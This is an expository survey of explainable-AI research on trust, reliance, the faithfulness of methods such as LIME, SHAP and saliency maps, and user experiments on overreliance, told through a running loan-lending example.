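Although the last of these is a failure of the explanation, an explanation that reveals a problem has succeeded. When LIME showed that the program for sorting online posts depended on the word "Posting", a sensible reader would have trusted the program less. Jacovi and colleagues therefore include increasing users' distrust of an untrustworthy system among the goals of XAI. An explanation method that raised trust in good and bad models alike would not help users tell them apart. So a rise in trust is not enough to show that the explanations in an experiment worked. The experiment also has to show that trust rose for the better model and fell for the worse one.

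It also matters who wants users to trust a system. A company may want customers to trust its product whether or not it is good, while a legislator should want trust only in systems that deserve it. Atf and Lewis borrow two terms for this distinction: "trust enforcement" means presenting selected facts to produce trust, and "trust empowerment" means giving people what they need to make up their own minds. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of experiments on user trust, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) observe that XAI research has concentrated on getting people to use good systems and neglected the danger of trusting too much.

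Besides explanations, trust can come from the reputation of a system's makers, which mattered most in Vienna, or from the system's past performance, which Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) mention in *What do algorithms explain?*. They also see no compelling reason to expect an explanation to convince the people affected by a decision, even when the model's users understand it.

Kästner and colleagues reject the hypothesis but keep a role for explanation. They argue that an accurate explanation can supply the justification in condition (b), making a system more trustworthy to somebody even if that person's trust never changes. They present this as a theoretical point that doesn't depend on experiments. But an explanation can supply that justification only if it bears on whether the system works properly, and the refused applicant's attributions gave no indication of that. Kästner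 and colleagues leave open which explanations can justify the belief, and under what conditions.

### How more trust can mean more mistakes

Simple arithmetic shows why an explanation that makes people follow an AI more readily can either help or hurt. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let g be the share of its correct answers that people accept, and r the share of its wrong answers that people correct, which is their rate of error recovery. Then the accuracy of people working with the AI is:

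accuracy = p·g + (1 − p)·r

The first term covers cases where the AI is right and the person follows it. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the person gives the right answer instead.

Now take an invented example. Without explanations, people accept 87.5% of the AI's correct answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations they find the AI more convincing, so g rises to 0.975 and r falls to 0.20. The effect on accuracy depends on how good the AI is:

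| AI's own accuracy | People without explanations | People with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| 75% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 60% | 72.5% | 66.5% |

With the 80% AI, the overall result is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.80 without explanations and 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.82 with them. Explanations add ten points on the cases the AI gets right and subtract thirty on the cases it gets wrong. These effects cancel when the AI is 75% accurate, because it is then right three times as often as it is wrong. If the AI is less accurate than that, explanations make the overall result worse.

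People's behaviour changes in the same way in every row, and a questionnaire about trust might well show the same increase. Even the improvement in the top row is a doubtful success, because the explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy rose only because there were few wrong answers to catch. If the lender later used the same model on a new kind of borrower and its accuracy dropped to 60%, habitually following it would become expensive. The example assumes that g and r stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, whereas real users might notice a bad model and become more careful. Experimenters can measure g and r directly.

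When a task has more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one can still choose another wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into a thousand categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations always let them tell whether it is right, and when it is wrong they do the task themselves. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Both have a g of 1 and neither accepts a wrong answer from the AI, so they differ only in r. Even an explanation that always shows whether the AI is right can therefore leave a user with the wrong answer almost half the time.

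### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Under the usual definition, whether reliance is appropriate depends on the outcome. Fok and Weld consider this unfair, arguing that an unlucky outcome doesn't make it inappropriate to have seen the best doctor in the world. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI prediction, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the AI on one application and overruled it on the other, though nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld propose judging people's strategy instead, so that relying on the AI is appropriate if, given the information available, the AI is more likely than the person to be right.

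Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measurement. They compare each person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own initial answer and the AI's recommendation. The rational decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in such circumstances and chooses the better bet. Reliance, in their definition, is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

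γ = Pr(choose the AI's answer | the two answers differ)

Reliance is appropriate when its level, γ, matches that of a rational decision-maker. It is measured only in cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell whom the person followed.

For example, suppose an officer writes down a verdict on each application before seeing the model's, and the two disagree on 100 applications. Sixty of the applicants are salaried, and the model is right for 80% of them. The other forty are self-employed, and the officer is right for 70% of them. The rational decision-maker follows the model for the salaried applicants and the officer for the self-employed, and can expect 76 correct decisions (48 + 28). Always following the model would give 60, and always following the officer would give 40. Choosing well between the two can therefore add up to 16 correct decisions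 compared with always following the model.

Suppose the real officer also sides with the model 60 times, but on 50 salaried applicants and 10 self-employed ones. The expected number of correct decisions falls to 66. The officer relies on the model as often as they should, but on the wrong cases, and so makes ten fewer correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this "discrimination loss" (in the sense of telling cases apart). They separate it from "reliance loss", which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Even the rational decision-maker makes 12 mistakes by following the model. Under the usual definition, all 12 are overreliance, but Guo and colleagues count none of them as such.

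This distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not significantly improve their performance, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following its advice on the wrong questions. Lowering people's trust in general would have helped little, because they lacked a way to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

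In another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, telling people how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the text, with about the same reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show when the AI's recommendations tend to match the truth, rather than only describing how the AI decides, as LIME and SHAP do. They also note that an explanation computed from the case and the recommendation would never change what the rational decision-maker does, because someone who already makes perfect use of both would learn nothing new from it. Such explanations can therefore help real people only by making up for limits in what those people can work out for themselves.

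The framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a task like setting the size of a loan, where a person might settle on a figure in between. Using it also requires estimating how likely each answer was to be right in each case, which is hard when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the outcomes in the data as if the rational decision-maker could foresee them. That brings back some of the hindsight they set out to remove and exaggerates how much better people could have done. They report that their conclusions held when they instead grouped similar cases, which avoids the problem.

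The accuracy formula is still sound over many decisions, because a lender wants to know how many came out right, and good and bad luck largely even out. The objection applies when someone uses a single bad outcome to show that a user was careless.

### Whether explanation and trust conflict

The promise that explanation leads to trust may have a deeper problem. Atf and Lewis describe a tension between the two: explanations prompt people to assess an AI's output critically, while fully trusting an AI means not constantly doubting it.

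Ferrario and Loi develop the idea using a philosophical account in which trusting someone means relying on them without monitoring them. A doctor who fully trusts a diagnostic AI believes it is trustworthy and therefore stops checking its outputs. But reading an explanation to decide whether an output is sound is a way of checking it, so explanations can't add to the doctor's trust in this sense. The doctor might see a few explanations and then stop checking, but Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations alone don't justify this, since they don't establish how reliable the AI is. Testing does establish this, so even if developers used explanations to find and fix faults, the reason to trust the improved model is its test results.

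Ferrario and Loi respond to this problem by considering a patient who relies on a doctor using the AI, rather than on the AI alone. The patient may reasonably trust that pair because the doctor doesn't trust the AI completely. In their example, a dermatologist's diagnosis of a skin lesion contradicts that of an AI that is more accurate on average. A heatmap shows that the AI's result depended on pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist keeps their own diagnosis. The explanation lowers the doctor's trust in that output and gives the patient more reason to trust the doctor.

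This works only if explanations help doctors catch mistakes. Ferrario and Loi say that their argument is theoretical and needs testing. Fok and Weld point out that it could fail when an AI's answer is right but its explanation looks wrong. In that case the dermatologist would have discarded a correct diagnosis, and this could happen fairly often with an AI that is more accurate than the doctor.

Another reply is that the conflict comes from the definition. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and their definition doesn't require a person who trusts a system to stop checking it. Visser and colleagues draw on psychologists who treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that someone can be high in both. Such a person expects a system to be useful but watches for ways it could do harm, an attitude some researchers call "healthy distrust". Visser and colleagues admit that the evidence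 for this view is thin and that much of the work on it repeats common-sense assumptions. But healthy distrust suits the loan officer better than full trust, because an officer who never checks the score will never override it.

However, users cannot keep checking a model indefinitely. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge for a path from what the explainer knows to what the listener knows. This search can fail even when both sides know everything relevant to their part, communicate perfectly and want the same thing. More knowledge can also make the explainer's task harder. A loan officer who examines every explanation will still have to take some of what the model does on trust.

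## Whether explanations describe the model accurately

A loan officer who reads an explanation has to trust it as well as the score. The refused applicant's attributions came from a separate calculation, and nobody can tell from the attributions alone whether they match how the model reached its score of 0.42.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. If the lender's model relied mainly on postcodes, an explanation that listed debt and missed payments would be plausible but unfaithful. LIME's finding about the word "Posting" was faithful, and it was useful because it was implausible.

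People can usually judge only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it describes the model accurately. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist, who would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis after learning that it was based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. If the radiologist learned this from a heatmap, that trust would be reasonable as long as the heatmap accurately showed what the model used. But a method that tended to highlight suspicious-looking tissue regardless of what the model used would make good and bad diagnoses look equally sound.

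### What a simpler account leaves out

Afroogh and colleagues argue against XAI partly on the grounds that an explanation simple enough to follow must omit or misstate some of what a complex model does. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that people could use a complete explanation in place of the model.

This argument shows that explanations are incomplete, not that they are unfaithful. The refused applicant's −0.12 for missed payments is the correct average, even though it doesn't show that missed payments count more heavily against someone with a lot of debt. Whether such a summary is good enough depends on what the reader wants to know and how complicated the model is. Renftle and colleagues argue that representing a model as a simple function can be trivial, difficult or impossible, depending on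 the application.

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) treat some methods as faithful by design because these methods compute exactly what an explicit formula specifies. Other methods, including many counterfactual generators, search for an answer and may not find one that meets their requirements. But a method can follow its formula exactly and still reveal little about the model. A 2018 experiment found this problem in two popular methods.

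### Heatmaps that survived a scrambled model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that replacing the weights with random numbers should change a faithful heatmap. They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting nearest the output. At each step they redrew the heatmaps and measured how similar the new ones were to the originals.

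In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to their correct labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, while GradCAM works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the calculation, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Their heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

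Integrated Gradients is another common method. After the top layers were randomized, the signs of its scores were unrelated to the original signs, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, so the outline of the picture shows through whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. A heatmap can therefore seem to show that a network relied on the bird when it only shows where the bird is.

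Later work found faults in the test. In a picture with one object, an accurate heatmap and an edge detector may highlight the same thing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some of the image's structure survives even in a randomised network. Failing the test is therefore strong grounds for suspicion but not proof. Passing it shows only that a heatmap depends on the model in some way, not that it describes the model correctly.

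Researchers still use the test, and some new methods do poorly on it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network to test its method, SplitLRP. The heatmaps hardly changed on two measures of similarity, scoring about 0.99 and 1.00 out of 1, but scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on a third. The heatmaps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which come from an image classifier designed to be interpretable, changed a great deal in the test.

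### A biased model that looked fair

LIME and SHAP both work by altering the input and recording how the output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. Suppose a lender wants to use a discriminatory model, and a regulator plans to inspect it with one of these methods. The altered applications tend to be odd combinations of facts that no real applicant would submit, so the lender can train a second program to recognise them. The rigged system, e, then works like this:

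e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real application; otherwise e(x) = ψ(x)

Here f is the discriminatory model and ψ is a harmless one. Real applicants get their decisions from f, but most of the regulator's altered copies of their data go to ψ, so the explanation describes ψ.

The researchers built such systems for data on criminal defendants, on crime in US communities and on German borrowers. The original model, f, used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. LIME ranked a harmless decoy input as the most important one in every test case for two of the datasets and in 91% of cases for the German borrowers. SHAP was harder to fool. One decoy fooled it in 84% to 100% of cases, but two decoys fooled it in only 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets where the researchers tried them, because SHAP tends to spread the contributions over several inputs. The systems built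 to fool SHAP also matched f's decisions in only 75% to 91% of test cases, so the lender would have had to give up some of the discrimination to hide the rest.

The experiment shows that explanations can hide bias from an inspector, but not that companies do this. A regulator could also have found the bias in these particular models without explanations, by comparing decisions about real people of different races or genders. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

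### When methods disagree

Two methods often explain the same output differently, which is a problem even for an honest company. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how the inputs ranked, or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, but not when only the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

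Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Suppose LIME's top three inputs for the refused applicant are missed payments, debt and income, in that order, and SHAP's are debt, missed payments and age. They share two of the three, so "feature agreement" is 2/3. None is in the same position, so "rank agreement" is 0. The researchers compared six methods on real data. For a program that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top inputs when the inputs were large regions. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, another gradient-based method, found a correlation of only 0.001.

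They also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation over the more faithful one. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer, but this represents 12 of these 14 people, so it is only a rough indication.

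Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because the methods may measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions of SHAP. One measures how the output would change if someone set an input to a typical value, and the other measures how the expected output changes when someone learns the input's value. Suppose the lender's model uses income and ignores postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. The first version gives postcode a contribution of zero, while the second can give it a substantial one because knowing the postcode helps to predict income and therefore the score. A loan officer who sees "postcode: −0.05" needs to know which version produced it, and the paper recommends that researchers always state this.

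Recent work has done more to explain disagreements between explanations than to remove them. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that even a single method gives different heatmaps when its settings change, such as the size of the grey square it uses to cover parts of an image. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to inputs that interact or are correlated, and reduces it by dividing the data into regions where these effects are small. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, although methods can agree and still be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a clue to how the model behaves, but notes that users lack streamlined ways to investigate it.

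Retraining a model can change its explanation even when the explanation method and its settings stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (meaning that it has no ties) all at once. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so one model may rely more on income and an equally good one more on the ratio. The ranking must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them, unless it reports the two inputs as tied.

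In their survey, 68% of 77 public datasets showed this instability. Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of flips below 1%, but the average describes the whole group of models, and a lender may use only one of them. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons, and Caraker and colleagues worry that those reasons could depend on the random numbers at the start of training. However, their theorem is about overall rankings, not the attributions for a single applicant. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that models of different types can make identical predictions and still receive systematically different attributions. A faithful explanation of one model can therefore be a poor guide to what matters in lending generally.

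### What an attribution can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a reader can use an attribution to predict how the model would respond to a small change in its input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

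A model with a single input, debt, shows the difficulty. The applicant owes £14,000 and scores 0.42, and the average score is 0.60, so completeness fixes the contribution of debt at −0.18. Now imagine two such models:

- In model A, reducing the debt to £13,000 raises the score to 0.44.
- In model B, the score dips in that range, so the same reduction lowers it to 0.40. Higher scores at other levels of debt keep the average at 0.60.

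The attribution is −0.18 in both cases. The applicant would naturally take it to mean that paying off £1,000 would help, but it would help only under model A.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any input and any case, provided the model is flexible enough. They consider every rule that a reader might use to answer a question such as "Does less debt raise the score?" from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule answers yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance that it answers no when the truth is no, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that:

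specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and said yes at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee better than that.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the data used to compute the average include cases outside the small range of interest, which is nearly always true. The second is that the model can behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but a simple weighted sum can't, and the attributions for it give the right answer.

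The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real models. To check, the researchers trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues were mistaken when they later described the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem limits what a reader can infer from an attribution, even if the attribution is exactly right.

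Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, a test of whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to it. But an applicant who wants to know what their score would be with £9,000 of debt needs only one run.

### A correct weight that misleads

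An input can be essential to a model even though it reveals nothing by itself about what the model predicts. Let y be the quantity to predict and d a disturbance unrelated to y, and suppose the model receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

The perfect model is x₁ − x₂, because (y + d) − d = y. The weight on x₂ is −1, equal in size to the weight on x₁, but knowing x₂ alone doesn't help predict y. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to cancel the disturbance d in x₁.

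Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that affects blood pressure but is no more common among older people. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model has to correct for age. With invented numbers, let y be the rise due to the disease and d the rise due to age. One patient's pressure is 40 points above a young person's normal level, of which 30 are typical for the patient's age. The model's output is 40 − 30 = 10. If the averages across all patients are 25 and 20, the average output is 5, and the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent gives:

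5 + 15 − 10 = 10

The contribution of blood pressure is +15 and that of age is −10. A lay reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that being older protects against the disease or that the model is biased against diagnosing older people. If age-related pressure rose by ten points, both inputs would rise by ten and the output would not change. If the hospital removed age to make the model fairer, the model would have to rely on blood pressure alone and tend to overestimate the disease in older patients.

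The attribution of −10 still correctly describes how the formula treats its inputs. If blood pressure stays at 40 and the age-related part rises from 30 to 40, the output falls from 10 to 0, because age now accounts for all of the pressure. The reader's mistake is to treat the attribution as a fact about age and disease.

This property is common among explanation methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found it in simulations of LIME, SHAP and several others. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived it mathematically for most of the methods they studied. The usual check on faithfulness is to remove an input and see whether the model gets worse. This doesn't expose the problem, because removing x₂ does make the model worse. According to the 2021 study,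 the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

Haufe and colleagues point to newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which under stated conditions give weight only to inputs that are statistically related to what is being predicted. That would suit the lay reader, but a developer deciding which measurements the hospital must keep collecting would be worse off, because the explanation would leave out an input the model needs.

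### Developers, checks and readable models

Defenders of XAI reply that its methods are meant for developers who know their limits. A developer who sees the word "Posting" in LIME's list can treat it as a lead, delete the message headers and check whether accuracy falls, so it matters less if the first explanation was only roughly right. But most of Krishna's participants had used these methods in their work, and few had a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. The reply also doesn't answer the critics' main point, because the refused applicant can't rerun the lender's model.

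People can check some explanations, most easily counterfactuals. If the lender runs the model with £9,000 of debt and gets 0.51, the counterfactual is true of the model. Slack's trick is also less likely to work on a realistic application like this, because it depends on inputs that look artificial. But no single run of the model could show that an attribution of −0.12 was wrong. Haufe and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods on artificial data where the right answer is already known, and Bove and colleagues say that developers should test faithfulness before anything else. These checks can rule out bad methods, but somebody with access to the model has to run them.

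Rudin (2019) gives a more radical answer, which is to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. According to Slack and colleagues, she objects that post-hoc explanations aren't necessarily faithful and that they present correlations, not the original computation. If the lender uses a points table, the applicant can read the computation itself without relying on a separate explanation that might be wrong. Anyone who read the table could also see a rule that deducted points for race.

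Using a readable model solves the problem of faithfulness, but people can still misinterpret the model. The model x₁ − x₂ is about as readable as a model can be, and a lay reader would misunderstand it in the same way. Haufe and colleagues make this point about interpretable models in general, though they grant that a model with fewer inputs leaves fewer to investigate. Readability also doesn't prevent the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe. They find the most extreme case in lasso, a technique that produces short formulas by dropping inputs. When two inputs are closely related, lasso can put all the weight on one and none on the other.

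A lender would also want to know whether a readable model is less accurate. For tables, it may not be. Krishna and colleagues trained four models on each of two tables, one of defendants and one of German borrowers. Logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, is the readable one:

| Model | Accuracy on defendants | Accuracy on borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
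| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The test for borrowers used 200 people, so the random forest's lead over logistic regression amounts to about two of them. On these data, a lender would have gained almost nothing by choosing a model that nobody could read. But two small tables of data can't settle the question for every lender, and Krishna and colleagues weren't trying to find the best possible model of each kind. They also say that complex models are often more accurate.

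The case is weaker for text and images. In the same paper, one neural network sorted news into four topics with 91% accuracy, and another chose the right label for a picture from 1,000 options on its first guess 70% of the time, but the researchers had no readable model to compare with either. Weighted counts of words might do well at sorting news. Pictures are harder, because a single pixel means very little, and a weighted sum of pixels wouldn't tell a person much even if it were accurate. Classifiers like the one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* are designed to be readable, but they still offer only a heatmap, which shows where in the picture the evidence was, but not what it was. Nobody has yet built a readable model that could replace a large language model for open-ended writing and conversation.

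## Whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors

If understanding a model helps people notice its mistakes, they should notice more of them with readable models, which they can follow without a separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. The model was a weighted sum of facts such as floor area and the number of bathrooms.

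The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The rest saw a model that priced apartments using either two facts or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. Both models gave the same rounded price for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the display. After ten practice apartments, each participant worked through twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

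People who could see the weights of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best, so they did understand it. But they didn't follow it noticeably more closely on the ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a model's weights corrected its mistake less than people who couldn't. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with prices closer to the US median.

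Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, and two further experiments support this. In one, participants gave an estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note on the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the weights almost disappeared. The note helped because it was about that particular apartment, whereas the weights are the same for every apartment. Similarly, a loan officer might gain more from a warning that few past borrowers resembled this applicant than from the model's formula.

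### Following wrong advice more closely

Attributions change from case to case, so they could draw attention to what is unusual about a particular case. Researchers testing this have to choose the AI's accuracy carefully. If the AI is much more accurate than the participants, explanations will look helpful even if they only make people follow the AI more readily.

Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2021 work with law-school admission questions, on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They also had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They were looking for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. According to Fok and Weld, people and the AI did achieve this together, but they also did so when participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, with no explanation. *Explanations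 Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) adds that explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse than they would have without its help.

Two experiments from 2026 examined attributions more closely. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw the AI's estimate of the applicant's suitability, from 0% to 100%. Three estimates were accurate, judged by the ratings of six psychology graduate students, and the researchers set the other three 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had raised or lowered the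 estimate.

The charts were easy to check against the CVs. For one underrated applicant, the chart showed that the final grade lowered the estimate a lot and their English lowered it somewhat, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such contradictions to alert people to the errors. Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong estimates than people who didn't, and the charts made little difference to how people treated the accurate estimates.

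Participants noticed that something was wrong. Their ratings differed from the wrong estimates by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. The charts weakened this reaction only slightly, with a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and distance from the wrong estimates. That result came from an exploratory analysis. The main test, of whether the charts made the wrong estimates more surprising, showed no effect.

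In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted how often an AI's advice changed people's answers for better or worse. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their first answer after seeing the AI's. About half of them also saw SHAP attributions. The AI was 98% accurate in ordinary testing, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that it was right only half the time in the experiment. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 1.0 of the twelve cars and from a wrong answer to a right one on 0.6, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

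Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. Other things being equal, people who found the AI's reasoning clear made fewer harmful switches. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people who did either made more harmful switches. In standard deviations, the overall effect of clarity on harmful switches is the sum of a direct effect, an effect through perceived competence and an effect through responsibility:

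−0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) = 0.173

This is fairly weak evidence against explanations. Receiving explanations raised clarity by only 0.192, so their effect through clarity is about 0.192 × 0.173, or 0.03. The plain correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The researchers randomised who received explanations, but they measured clarity, competence and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so people who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly because they had followed it.

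### Why people don't check

One proposed reason for these results is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, but the ratings give this theory little support. In the hiring experiment, people with charts didn't rate the AI as more competent or say they trusted it more, and trust barely differed between the two groups in the car experiment. The people with charts in the hiring experiment did say they understood the AI better (3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), although they were no better at spotting its errors.

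Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people judge whether checking is worth the effort. A simplified version of their account needs only three quantities. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, B the value of a right answer and c the cost of checking, and suppose that checking always leads to the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth p × B on average, while checking is worth B − c. Checking therefore pays only if:

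(1 − p) × B > c

If a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. An explanation encourages checking if it reduces the effort required. If assessing the explanation takes as much work as the original task, there is no reason to expect people to catch more errors. By the same calculation, checking an AI that is right 99% of the time is worth only half a cent of effort, so people have less reason to check as AI improves.

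On this account, Bansal's explanations failed because they didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. The reviews were easy to judge without help, and the explanations for the law-school questions were about as hard to follow as the questions themselves.

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the true one 80% of the time. An explanation showed the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

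| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; highlighted route or no explanation | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes only |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right…") | Written directions led to more overreliance than highlighting |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the route made the error | Overreliance fell to 0% when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
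| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to have an explanation | People valued explanations more in harder mazes, and highlighting more than written directions |

People could solve the small 10-by-10 mazes at a glance, so a highlighted route saved them little work. In the 50-by-50 mazes, it saved them a lot of work and made their final answers more accurate. This is a clear exception to the third premise of the case against XAI, that explanations do not reliably improve decisions.

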